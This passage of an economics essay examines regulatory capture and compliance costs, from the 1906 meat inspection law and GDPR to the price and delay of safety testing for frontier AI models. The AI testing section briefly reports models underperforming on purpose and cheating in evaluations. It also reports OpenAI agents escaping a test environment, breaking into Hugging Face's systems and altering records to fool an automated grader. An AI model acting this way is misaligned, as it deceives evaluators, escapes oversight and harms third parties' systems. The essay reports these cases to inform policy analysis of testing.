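Its profit is again the square of that amount. The table shows the results for one firm and nine rivals, with a − c at $100.

| Added cost for the firm | Added cost for each rival | Rise in price | Change in the firm's profit | Change in each rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $2 | $1.82 | −4% | −4% |
| $2 | $3 | $2.64 | +14% | −8% |
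| $2 | $4 | $3.45 | +35% | −12% |

An extra dollar on the rivals' costs turns a firm's 4% loss into a 14% gain. As before, treating the firms' products as identical exaggerates the effect. In a market of ten firms, a firm gains if its rivals' added cost is more than 11% above its own, but in a market of two, the rival's added cost must be more than twice its own.

A rule that makes every firm buy the same part at the same price has no such effect. Costs can differ when firms make their products in different ways. In a case that reached the US Supreme Court in 1965, a small coal company accused the large ones of agreeing with the miners' union to impose high wages on the whole industry. The large mines had machines and needed fewer miners per ton, so a wage increase would add less to their cost per ton.

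### Fixed costs and the firm that never starts

A pure per-unit cost, like the $1 switch in every heater, doesn't favour large companies over small ones, though a large buyer may get a discount on switches. A fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of a small company's sales. A $10 million testing programme is 0.1% of sales for a company that sells $10 billion a year, and 20% for one that sells $50 million.

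A fixed cost doesn't raise prices, so at first it leaves every firm with less money. A large company benefits only if the cost drives out a competitor or stops one from entering.

Suppose two firms in the model each earn $1,111 and a third is thinking of joining them. With three firms, each would earn $625. If the newcomer has to spend $500 on a factory, it makes $125, so it enters. Now suppose a rule makes every firm spend a fixed $150 on testing. The newcomer would lose $25, so it stays out. The two incumbents keep $961 each after paying for their tests, which is $336 more than they would have earned with a third competitor and no rule.

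If the third firm has already built its factory, it still earns $475 after paying for the tests and has no reason to leave, so the rule costs all three firms $150 without protecting any of them. An incumbent might therefore support a testing rule before a competitor arrives and oppose the same rule afterward.

Audit costs can fall much more heavily on small companies than on large ones. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, passed after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, required many American companies to pay for outside checks on their financial controls. A 2006 report by the audit office of Congress found that median audit fees were $1.14 per $100 of revenue at public companies worth $75 million or less, and 13 cents at those worth more than $1 billion. The law did not create the whole gap, because small companies would have paid proportionally more for audits without it.

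Across all regulation, though, medium-sized firms appear to spend the largest share of their wages on compliance. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) estimates this share from records of jobs at American workplaces from 2002 to 2014 and descriptions of the tasks in each job. The average was 1.34% of the wage bill. The share rose with size up to about 500 employees and then fell. A likely reason is that many rules exempt small firms, or inspectors leave them alone, while very large firms can spread the work over more sales.

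### When old products are exempt

Grandfathering exempts existing products or factories from a rule that new ones must meet. Governments often do this for good reasons. Rebuilding an old factory can cost far more than designing a new one to the same standard, and owners who followed the law when they built it can fairly complain if the law changes. But the exemption also gives incumbents an unearned advantage. In the example above, exempting the two existing firms from testing would leave each with the full $1,111 while still keeping the newcomer out.

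American cement is the best-studied case. Stephen Ryan's *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry* (2012) examined the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act, which made it harder to get a new cement plant approved. Ryan used data on when companies opened, closed and expanded plants to estimate the cost of each decision. The amendments significantly raised the cost of entering the market. Because fewer competitors entered, buyers and producers together lost between $810 million and $3.2 billion. A conventional analysis, which adds up compliance costs and ignores entry, would have shown a loss for existing producers, when they actually gained. The estimated loss depends on a complicated model of how companies make decisions, and it leaves out the health benefits of cleaner air.

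Grandfathering can also work against a rule's purpose, because owners keep exempt old plants running longer when new ones are expensive. The protection it gives fades as exempt plants or products wear out or go out of date, so it is worth much more to the owner of a cement plant than to a company that replaces its product every year.

### Who would pay to inspect the meat

The meat inspection law that Congress passed in 1906 is a standard example of large firms welcoming regulation. Three Chicago companies, Armour, Swift and Morris, had grown so large that critics called them the Beef Trust. Under an 1891 law, taxpayers already paid for federal inspectors to examine animals at many of the larger plants. According to *Playing the Defense* (Newman 2024), the government's stamp let the big packers charge an eighth to a quarter of a cent more for each product. But the inspectors also condemned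 diseased animals, and the big packers had to bear that loss while smaller rivals without inspectors did not.

In February 1906 Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* described diseased animals and rats in Chicago's meatpacking plants, and meat sales fell. Senator Albert Beveridge proposed a bill to inspect all meat sold abroad or across state lines, set sanitary standards for the plants, and charge the packers for inspection. President Theodore Roosevelt's *Special Message* (1906) asked Congress for a fee of no more than 8 cents on each animal slaughtered. Roosevelt would have preferred the government to pay, but he feared that once the public lost interest, Congress could easily defeat the law by underfunding inspection.

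The large packers accepted inspection but fought the fee. Speaking for them, Thomas Wilson of Morris & Co. told a House committee that he had no objection to any number of inspectors, "provided we do not have to pay for them". Their only other major demand, Kolko reports in *The Triumph of Conservatism* (1963), was that they not have to print dates on canned meat, because customers might refuse older cans that were still good to eat.

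Cattle raisers disliked the fee too, because they expected to end up paying it. Their lawyer, Samuel Cowan, argued that the packers could take it out of the price they paid for cattle, according to The Sunday Oregonian's *Written by Woman* (1906). That would pass the cost through to suppliers instead of customers. But the scandal threatened the raisers much more than the fee did. Cowan read out a telegram predicting that cattle would lose at least $4 a head in value, fifty times the maximum fee, and said the raisers would rather pay for inspection than do without the law.

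The packers won on both points. The law Roosevelt signed on June 30 gave the inspectors $3 million a year from the Treasury. The funding was permanent, which partly addressed his worry about future budgets.

We can check the 8-cent limit against figures in Farrington (1908), *The Need of State and Municipal Meat Inspection to Supplement Federal Inspection*, a paper by an official at the agency that ran the inspections. In fiscal year 1907, the agency spent $2.16 million and packers slaughtered about 52.8 million animals under its supervision, which comes to about 4 cents per animal. Even at 8 cents, the fee would have cost the industry only $4.2 million a year, and a steer probably sold for $40 or more.

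Armour would have paid the same fee per animal as a packer with a single plant. Much of the cost of meeting the sanitary standards was fixed, so it came to more per animal for small packers. The large packers opposed the fee but accepted the standards, as we would expect from companies that wanted to raise their rivals' costs. But we would expect the same from companies that saw a chance to have the Treasury pay instead of them, so their position doesn't show which motive they had.

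### What happened to the small packers

Newman describes three ways the law hurt small packers. They had to rebuild their plants, while the big companies' newer buildings needed fewer changes. Inspectors now condemned their diseased animals as well. And the government could refuse to send an inspector to a plant it considered too small, and without an inspector the plant had to stop selling across state lines.

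Even with the fee, small plants would have needed a subsidy, either from the Treasury or from the fees of large plants. The agency spent about $940 per employee in 1907, so at 8 cents an animal, a plant would have had to slaughter nearly 12,000 animals a year to pay for one inspector.

By Newman's count, the number of packers in interstate trade fell from 923 in 1906 to 300 in 1910. Over the same years, Armour's annual profit rose from 6% of its net worth to more than 9%. There are several reasons to be careful with these figures, even though they look damning.

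By Farrington's figures, the number of plants under federal inspection rose from 163 to 708 in the law's first year. This count and the count of packers could both be right, though they seem to conflict, because one is of plants and the other of firms, and a large firm could own many plants. Most of the 923 packers also can't have had federal inspection before the law, so hundreds of plants may have come under inspection while hundreds of other packers gave up interstate trade.

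A packer could give up interstate trade and stay in business, because the law did not cover meat sold within the packer's own state. Farrington estimated that butchers outside the federal system slaughtered about 26 million animals in 1907, roughly a third of all those killed for sale. One butcher at an uninspected slaughterhouse admitted that people used it because they feared federal inspectors would condemn their sick cattle.

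Armour's profits are also hard to interpret, because 1906 was the year of the scandal and almost any later year would have looked better. The large Chicago packers' share of federally inspected slaughter rose from 60% in 1908 to 69% in 1919, but the First World War had greatly increased demand for their exports. Their share fell to 58% by 1929, as refrigerated trucks let packers move closer to the farms and grocery chains started to buy directly from smaller firms. If the law gave the large packers an advantage, it was not enough to protect them from these changes.

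The industry also estimated that the law added three to five cents to the price of a pound of meat, which is hard to believe. On a steer that yields 500 pounds of beef, that would be $15 to $25, or several hundred times the cost of inspection. Rebuilding and condemned carcasses explain some of the difference, but they would need to have been extraordinarily expensive to explain most of it.

Some of the small packers may have deserved to close. Indiana's board of health inspected 327 slaughterhouses without federal inspection and found that only 23 met the state's sanitary standards. Farrington, who cites the survey, worked for the agency that wanted more inspection, but the state did the survey itself. Newman replies that thorough cooking made even diseased meat safe, and that inspectors condemned a lot of meat that poorer customers would gladly have bought. Cooking may have made meat with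 some diseases safe, but that is a weak argument for selling meat from a filthy slaughterhouse without telling the customer.

### Europe's data protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, limits what companies may do with personal information and allows fines of up to 4% of their worldwide revenue. Much of the cost of complying is fixed, because a company needs lawyers, records and new software however many customers it has.

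*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, 2023) tracked more than 27,000 leading websites and the outside companies that supplied them with advertising, visitor statistics and similar services. In the week after the law took effect, websites used 15% fewer of these suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, and a standard index of market concentration rose by 17%. Google and Facebook gained the most in relative terms.

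By the end of 2018, however, websites were using about as many suppliers as before, and the overall market was no more concentrated than it had been. Concentration stayed higher only among advertising suppliers, which regulators were watching most closely. Websites may have dropped suppliers out of caution, then added them back when few fines followed. An economist who measured only the first week would have reported a large, harmful effect on competition, though little of it remained by the end of the year.

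The effect on mobile apps was larger. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Rebecca Janßen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the law took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half. The fall in new apps is more worrying, since many of the apps that disappeared had few users. Nobody can tell in advance which new apps will become popular, so halving their number probably deprived users of some good ones. The law's effect is hard to isolate, because most apps in the store were available in Europe, leaving few similar apps for comparison, and because Google occasionally removes neglected apps for its own reasons.

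Investors also seem to have become more cautious. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, 2018) compared young technology companies in the EU and the United States. After GDPR took effect, the number of deals per week in the EU fell by 17.6% relative to the United States, and the amount raised in an average deal fell by 39.6%. The comparison accounts for worldwide trends, but not for changes specific to the EU or the United States. American venture funding grew strongly in 2018, which would have made Europe look worse even if GDPR had had no effect. The study also covers only the first few months, when investors knew least about how regulators would behave.

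*Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022), by Chinchih Chen, Carl Benedikt Frey and Giorgio Presidente, compared companies around the world that were more and less exposed to the GDPR. Profits at exposed companies fell by about 8% and sales by about 2%. The fall in profits was almost twice as large at small technology companies, while large technology companies were relatively unaffected.

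Together, these studies are good evidence that the law hurt small firms more than large ones, at least for a while. Some of the losses may have been intended. A website that shares its visitors' data with fewer companies is doing what the law's supporters wanted, and an app that could survive only by selling personal data is no great loss. The studies measure the law's effects on firms and mostly don't estimate the value of privacy.

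### What a charge of capture has to prove

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator or rule comes to serve the firms it is meant to restrain. People often infer it from the fact that a large company supports a rule, as critics of some AI companies have done. Spelled out, the argument needs five premises:

1. The company supported the rule or helped to write it.
2. The rule leaves the company better off than it would otherwise have been.
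3. The company supported the rule for that reason.
4. Its support changed what the government did.
5. The public is worse off than it would have been under some realistic alternative.

The European law favours some large companies, if only relative to their rivals, but large American technology companies lobbied hard to weaken it while it was being written. A rule can therefore favour big firms that never wanted it, so we can't infer who was responsible for a rule from who gained by it.

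To meet Newman's demanding standard for the meat law, a historian has to show that an interest group had a selfish motive and lobbied for the policy before it was adopted, and that the policy then benefited the group and harmed society. These requirements cover every premise except the fourth, since a company may lobby for something that would have happened anyway. In 1906 the government was also under heavy pressure from other sources. Wade, in *The Problem with Classroom Use of Upton Sinclair's The Jungle*, attributes the push for a law to the public's disgust at the novel, which is close to what James Q. Wilson called entrepreneurial politics.

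The packers' influence is much clearer in the bill's details. The Senate had passed a version that charged them for inspection, but after they lobbied the House, the Treasury paid instead. The cattle raisers had also wanted this change. In *Letter from Theodore Roosevelt to James Wolcott Wadsworth* (1906), Roosevelt also complained to the congressman, who had rewritten the bill, that a clause on court review showed "a deliberate purpose to interfere with effective administration". Wadsworth answered that the packers themselves had insisted on a rigid inspection law because their business depended on it.

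Historians disagree about who pushed for meat inspection. Kolko described the big packers as warm friends of regulation, especially when it mainly affected their small competitors. Newman agrees that the big packers gained but thinks they were mostly defending themselves against a worse bill, and finds no instance of them lobbying for a cartel. Libecap (1991), in *The Rise of the Chicago Packers and the Origins of Meat Inspection*, traces the earlier law of 1891 partly to local slaughterhouses and farmers who felt threatened by the Chicago companies. If that is right, small firms helped to start a system that later put many of them at a disadvantage.

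A company's support for a rule is weak evidence of capture because companies have many other reasons to support rules. The company may expect something worse if the bill fails. It may already meet the standard and want its competitors to meet it too. Wilson told the House committee that small packers had "a tremendous advantage" because they paid nothing for condemned animals, and DNA sellers make the same complaint about rivals that don't screen. Or the company may need the public to trust the whole industry again, as the packers did in 1906.

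A company's support for a rule is also weak evidence of public spirit, since the company can describe any of these motives as concern for safety. But a rule can be good even if its supporters are selfish. The meatpackers wanted a government stamp to help them sell meat abroad, but the stamp was useful to customers only if the inspection was real.

A company's response to amendments reveals more about its motives than general statements of support do. A company that wants safety should accept a change that lowers small firms' costs without weakening the rule, such as public money for their tests, while one that wants to keep rivals out will look for reasons to object. Whether the company accepts requirements that would be awkward for itself is also evidence. The packers' resistance to dates on cans counts against them, though not heavily, because a date can mislead customers about meat that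 keeps for years.

Private documents are better evidence still, as the table saw lawsuits showed. For the meat law, Kolko quotes a letter from the banker George Perkins to his partner J. P. Morgan, which said the law would give the packers a government certificate for their goods all over the world. The letter shows that a well-placed financier expected the law to be good for business, but it is only indirect evidence of what the packers themselves wanted. The advantage Perkins described was in foreign sales, and he did not mention driving out small competitors.

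To establish the last premise, harm to the public, we need to know which firms left and why. A rule that closes clean plants because they can't afford the paperwork reduces competition without benefiting customers, while a rule that closes dirty plants is working as intended, even though large firms benefit in both cases. Newman's figures, which show a fall from 923 packers to 300, don't show which of these happened.

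## What safety testing costs for each AI model

Meat inspection hurt small packers partly because they had fewer animals to spread the fixed costs over. Testing an AI model also has a large fixed cost, but it can delay a release as well, and delay costs the most for developers with a lot of business to lose. A testing rule could therefore burden small developers mainly through the price of the tests and large ones mainly through the delay.

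### What a tester does

Companies that train the most capable AI models, called frontier developers, test each model before release to see whether it could do serious harm, for instance by writing code that breaks into computers. Testers give the model hundreds of tasks and score the results. They also try to make it misbehave, which is called red-teaming, and check whether users can get around the safeguards that block harmful requests.

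A low score can mislead testers, because the model may be doing badly on purpose. METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), using AI to review GPT-5's reasoning helped show that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. The review also caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions to help METR judge whether it could trust the results.

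Outsiders can conduct an independent risk evaluation, which assesses how dangerous a model is, or a compliance audit, which checks whether the developer follows the law and its own published safety rules. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for how outside checks should work, combines the two and sets out four levels of thoroughness. At the lowest level, a small team spends a few weeks or months testing the model, mostly from the outside, and largely relies on what the company says about its own practices. At the next level, auditors spend months repeating some of the company's tests, reading its records and interviewing staff. At the top level, auditors would detect even deliberate deception by the company, but this isn't feasible yet.

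### Computing and staff

Computing is the easiest cost to price. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026), a research project that tests AI agents on standard sets of tasks called benchmarks, spent about $40,000 across nine models and nine benchmarks, or roughly $4,400 per model. But an agent that succeeds at a task once may fail the next time, so a careful tester repeats each test. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) calculates that running everything eight times would raise the total to about $320,000, or $36,000 per model.

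Harder tests cost more. *AutoformBench* (2026), a benchmark of advanced mathematics, cost $125,606 to run on nine models, or about $14,000 each. More than half of that went to tasks that at most one model could solve. Safety testers face the same problem because they need to know what a model can do at the limit of its ability. Still, a hundred benchmarks as expensive as this one would cost only $1.4 million per model.

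A useful outside safety check can be very cheap. In early 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. The budget of AVERI, a new institute that former OpenAI policy chief Miles Brundage set up to promote safety audits, gives a rough price for that time. AVERI wanted $13 million to cover 14 staff and two years of operations (Fortune, 2026), or about $464,000 per person per year, including overheads. At that rate, three weeks of one person's time costs about $27,000.

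A full audit needs more people for longer. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that the lowest level of audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, the next $1 million or more, and the top two several million dollars a year, but it describes the uncertainty in these figures as very high. An evaluator also has to pay for work between audits, such as writing new tests. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, but the money will also fund research and incident investigations, so dividing it by the number of models METR tests would not give a reliable cost per model.

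### Access and repairs

Outside evaluators need to see things that a developer would rather keep private. Anthropic has given six METR employees company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk-assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The METR employees still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the model.

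Laptops and desks for six people cost almost nothing. The companies worry more about losing trade secrets, and Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Hackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key that gave access to publicly available models, though it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

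A developer might limit this risk by offering evaluators more questions to the model or more computing power instead of access to its inner workings. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) tested this idea by training small neural networks to act as auditors and varying what each one could see and use. Extra questions and computing power helped more than seeing the model's inner workings when the task was to measure whether a model treated two groups differently. But seeing the inner workings was decisive when the task was to catch a developer passing off the answer to one question as the answer to another. More questions and computing power therefore can't always make up for a developer's refusal to give access. The models in both tasks were tiny, so the trade-off could be quite different for a frontier model.

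An evaluation can also be cheap because the evaluators aren't allowed to do much. In 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Goyal and colleagues write that three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, over six days. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

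The cost of repairs is harder to predict. If a model fails a test, the developer may be able to add a filter in a few days, or it may have to retrain the model and test it again. The rule adds to the developer's costs only if the developer would otherwise have released the model without the repair, or if the test found a fault that wasn't there. In other cases, the developer would have fixed the fault anyway and has only learned about it sooner.

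### Few customers or many releases

Most of these costs recur with each release but don't grow with the number of users, so they weigh most on developers with many releases or few customers. Suppose testing costs $2 million per model.

| Developer's revenue | Releases a year | Testing bill | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 2 | $4 million | 0.008% |
| $50 billion | 12 | $24 million | 0.05% |
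| $50 million | 2 | $4 million | 8% |
| $50 million | 12 | $24 million | 48% |

The large developer would barely notice the bill even if it released a model every month. The small one could perhaps afford two releases a year but certainly not twelve, so it would have to combine its improvements into fewer, larger releases. The burden of frequent releases is somewhat lower than the table suggests, because a developer can reuse many of its tests and its arrangements with evaluators. The law also may not apply to a small company, depending on how it defines a frontier developer.

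### Two attempts to estimate compliance costs

The Future Society, a nonprofit that wanted stricter rules, published one of the earliest estimates in its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). It estimated the cost of complying with Article 28b, a demanding provision drafted by the European Parliament. It assumed that each model would need five extra staff on San Francisco salaries for at least three months, an outside evaluation, a second evaluation in case it failed the first, and €360,000 of documentation and quality management. It based these figures on public information, interviews with experts and the cost of similar work in industries such as cars and medical devices.

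Testing would cost a total of about €820,000 for the smallest model in the analysis and €1.4 million for the largest, which would take a hundred times as much computation to train. Because the cost of building a model rises much faster than the cost of testing it, testing's share of the investment needed to build the model falls from 1.34% to 0.07%.

These percentages are shares of an investment that includes staff and energy, although people sometimes describe them as shares of computing costs. The investment also includes the full price of the chips, even though a developer can reuse them for later models, so compliance looks cheaper than it is. For GPT-4, The Future Society put the cost of compliance at 0.22% of an investment of €457 million. If training took up three months of the hardware's four-year life, the model's fair share of the investment would be only about €69 million, and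 compliance would be about 1.5% of that, which is still small. More seriously, the analysis put no price on delay, although it assumed that internal evaluations would take three to five months.

The estimate is now mostly of historical interest, because Article 28b never became law in that form. The final AI Act puts its heaviest duties on models with "systemic risk". *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* notes that the Act presumes a model has high-impact capabilities if training took more than 10^25 calculations. The often-quoted 1.34% is for a model trained with a tenth as many. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet their duties. The European Commission describes its safety chapter as relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models. Those companies have to submit a safety report before each release and update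 it as risks change, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The final Code also kept a requirement for independent outside evaluation that negotiators had discussed removing, according to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge (2025).

The Future Society allowed €101,000 to €410,000 for outside evaluation, which now looks low because the cheapest audit in *Frontier AI Auditing* starts at $300,000.

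In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, Rinehart (2025) asked three AI chatbots to act as compliance officers and estimate how many hours certain rules would take to follow. One was a proposed federal rule that would have made developers of advanced models report to the Commerce Department every quarter. The official estimate worked out at 333 hours per company per year. For the first year, ChatGPT estimated 280 hours, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140.

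These numbers are weak evidence for Rinehart's conclusion that official figures are probably too low. The chatbots' estimates differed by a factor of four, one was below the official figure, and none was based on records of what companies had spent. A better reason to doubt the 333 hours is that Rinehart got it by dividing the government's estimate of 5,000 total hours by 15 companies, when the government expected the rule to cover between zero and 15. If only five companies had to report, the average would be 1,000 hours each, close to Claude's answer.

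The other two rules in the comparison were California privacy rules, one on risk assessments and one on automated decisions. None of the three required anyone to test a model, so the results cover only paperwork. At $148 an hour, a consultant's rate that Rinehart uses elsewhere, even 1,140 hours would cost about $169,000.

### Anthropic and Accenture

Much larger sums appeared in September 2026, when Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* stated that Anthropic and the consulting company Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity to evaluate Anthropic's models. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion article in The American Conservative, says that Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion over the same period to do the evaluations, but Anthropic did not announce such a payment.

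The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported that Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly for now, but wants pooled or government money to replace its funding in the long term. Neither company has announced how much of the $1 billion will go to Accenture as fees.

The work covers evaluating and red-teaming models, checking whether they behave as intended, and testing their safeguards. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead it. The evaluators will work inside Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's, so they can watch models during training and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments.

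Anthropic's share averages at least $200 million a year, dozens of times the estimate of several million a year for a thorough audit. Dividing that share by the number of models Anthropic releases would not give the cost of testing one model. The two companies also plan to work with other evaluators and developers, according to CNA's *Anthropic, Accenture to invest $2 billion in AI model evaluation*, and some of the money will presumably go to training people and building tools that they can use for years. The commitment shows that a large developer can consider spending far more on evaluation than any of the estimates above, but because it is voluntary, it doesn't indicate what a law would require.

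### What a four-week wait costs

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer has annual revenue of $50 billion and that a new model will add 5%, or $2.5 billion a year. The developer forgoes about $48 million for each week it delays the release, or about $190 million over four weeks. If the tests cost $10 million, which is more than most of the estimates above, the four-week delay costs about nineteen times as much as the tests.

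The cost of a delay is the lost profit, not the lost revenue. If running the model for customers would have taken half of the extra revenue, a four-week delay costs $96 million, still almost ten times the testing bill. The table shows results under other assumptions.

| Releases and waits | Testing bill per year | Revenue forgone per year |
|---|---|---|
| One release, one-week wait | $10 million | $48 million |
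| One release, four-week wait | $10 million | $192 million |
| One release, twelve-week wait | $10 million | $577 million |
| Four releases that each add 5%, four-week waits | $40 million | $769 million |
| Twelve releases that each add 1.67%, four-week waits | $120 million | $769 million |
| One release, five jurisdictions with separate tests, all at the same time | $50 million | $192 million |
| One release, five jurisdictions with separate tests, one after another | $50 million | $962 million |

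Splitting the same improvements into twelve releases instead of four triples the testing bill but leaves the forgone revenue unchanged, because delaying a smaller release loses less revenue. A developer that mainly fears delay has little reason to care how often it must test, as long as the wait for each model doesn't get longer. The figures in the table are for a developer that keeps working on the next model during the wait. If that work stopped, the delays would accumulate, and the fourth model would come out sixteen weeks late.

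When several jurisdictions require tests, the cost depends more on whether the tests run at the same time or in sequence than on how many there are. Five sets of tests at once add $40 million to the bill, while five in a row add $770 million in forgone revenue. The second figure is the worst case, because it assumes the developer can't sell the model anywhere until every jurisdiction has approved it. If the developer had to hold the model back only in one jurisdiction with a fifth of its customers, it would forgo $38 million over a four-week wait. If every jurisdiction accepted the same test results, the extra cost would almost disappear. Large developers therefore have a reason to want one national rule instead of many state ones.

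For a small developer, by contrast, the tests cost more than the delay. Suppose a company earns $50 million a year and a new model will add $25 million a year. A four-week delay would lose it only about $1.9 million, while a $10 million testing bill would take a fifth of its current annual revenue. At that price, the tests cost more than a four-week delay for any model that adds less than $130 million a year. Small developers might therefore ask for cheaper tests or an exemption, and large ones for deadlines by which the evaluators must finish.

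A real wait might cost less than this, because the tests can overlap with launch preparations and some customers will buy the model later. The cost also depends on whether rivals have to wait. If they all do, customers have less reason to leave, but if an exempt rival launches a better model during those four weeks, some customers may leave for good.

The risk of failing a test adds to the expected cost. If the model had a 10% chance of needing eight more weeks of repairs, the expected loss would be about $38 million in revenue, almost four times the price of the tests. Carmakers faced a similar risk with the braking standard.

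If a thorough audit began only when the model was finished and took three months, the developer would forgo about $625 million. Auditors can avoid most of this loss by starting on earlier versions, but then they have to confirm that their conclusions still hold for the version that customers get. Evaluators who already work inside the company may be able to do this faster, which could make them worth their cost to a large developer. Evaluators can also assess the company instead of each release, which need not delay any particular model. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report.

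### Will AI make testing cheap?

*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* argues that AI systems will soon do much of the work of complying with AI rules. They could run the tests, attack the model to find weaknesses, write the reports and correspond with regulators. If so, the cost of meeting any given standard should fall as AI improves, which would weaken objections to regulation based on cost.

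Some of this work is already automated. METR used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning, and *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) found that an AI system could check whether a benchmark's tasks are sound for about 60 cents a task, or $200 to $400 for a benchmark of 500 tasks. Automation can also save time. The software behind the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* cut the time for an evaluation from weeks to hours by running many tests at once.

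A large developer gains far more from faster testing than from cheaper testing. In the example, cutting its $10 million testing bill by 90% saves $9 million, while cutting a four-week wait by one week saves $48 million in revenue. A small developer gains more from the lower bill, which would fall from 20% of its revenue to 2%. Cheap automated testing would therefore remove much of the competitive disadvantage that testing costs create for small developers, and with it one of the strongest objections to a testing rule.

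Cheaper computing has not made testing cheaper so far. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the overall cost of benchmarking was rising even though the price of running a model at a given level of ability was falling. Testers want to test the newest models, which are larger and reason at greater length. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, automation could lower the price of an audit, but auditors may need to spend the savings on more computing power as the stakes rise.

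Testers can't easily save money by running fewer tests either. For simple question-and-answer benchmarks, researchers have cut the computation by a factor of 100 to 200 while ranking the models in nearly the same order. But for tests in which an agent carries out a long task, *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports a reduction by a factor of only 2 to 3.5. *EarlyEval* (2026) proposes predicting an agent's result before it finishes the task, which might help. These shortcuts work best for comparing models, but safety testers usually need to know something else, such as whether a model can carry out a particular attack. A shortcut that ranks models correctly could still skip the one task that would reveal the danger.

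Automated testers may also be unreliable. According to *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face also altered the records of what they had done, to fool an automated grader. If models can do that, somebody has to check the automated testers, and people will probably have to do some of that work for a while.

Some costs won't fall however good the technology gets. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* acknowledges that AI agents can't guard a data centre, replace human judgement where a rule demands it, or shorten a waiting period fixed by law, such as six months during which a developer may not distribute its most advanced models. If such a rule stopped the developer in the example from selling its new model at all, the developer would forgo $1.25 billion, even if the tests were free.

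The paper also proposes that a law could avoid imposing costly rules too early by including an "automatability trigger", which would delay it until AI could do most of the compliance work below a set cost. This would protect small developers, but it would leave the public without the rule in the meantime. By the time AI can run a safety test on its own, the models that need testing may be much more dangerous. Developers would also know best whether the technology was ready, and those that disliked the rule would have an incentive to say it wasn't.

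## How AI developers have lined up on testing rules

If those estimates are roughly right, we would expect large AI developers to object mainly to delay, and small ones to object mainly to the price of the tests unless the law exempts them. Since 2024, legislators in four American states have proposed outside checks on frontier developers. Companies and trade groups have had to take sides in public, so we can compare their actions with what each explanation predicts.

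### Five state bills

All five bills in the table called at some stage for a yearly compliance audit. Only the Massachusetts bill adds an independent risk evaluation of the models themselves.

Four of the trade groups in the table represent technology companies in general: NetChoice, TechNet, the Chamber of Progress, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA). The American Innovators Network (AIN), backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, represents startups and small AI companies.

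| Bill | Outside check | How often | In favour | Against | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Compliance audit | Yearly from 2026 | Anthropic (cautiously, after amendments), Elon Musk | OpenAI, Google, Meta | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Compliance audit, in an earlier draft only | Yearly from 2030 | Anthropic (the final version) | Several trade groups | Signed in September 2025 without audits |
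| New York RAISE Act | Compliance audit | Yearly | Some startups and investors | NetChoice, Chamber of Progress, AIN | Signed in December 2025; audit dropped in March 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Compliance audit | Yearly from 2028 | OpenAI, Anthropic | NetChoice, CCIA, Chamber of Progress; AIN and TechNet criticised the audit | Signed on July 6, 2026 |
| Massachusetts Senate proposal | Risk evaluation, plus a compliance audit | Evaluation at least every 120 days, audit yearly | Anthropic | OpenAI, Google | Passed the Senate on July 23, 2026; still in negotiation |

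The California bills are weak evidence of what AI developers think about audits. Besides audits, SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, and it would have let the state's attorney general sue them when a model caused serious harm. In his veto message, Governor Gavin Newsom objected mainly that the bill singled out models by size and cost instead of by how people would use them. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reported that Anthropic was the only major AI company to support SB 53 publicly, and that OpenAI said after it passed that it could "live with it". By then the bill did not require audits, so we can't infer from either position what the companies thought of them.

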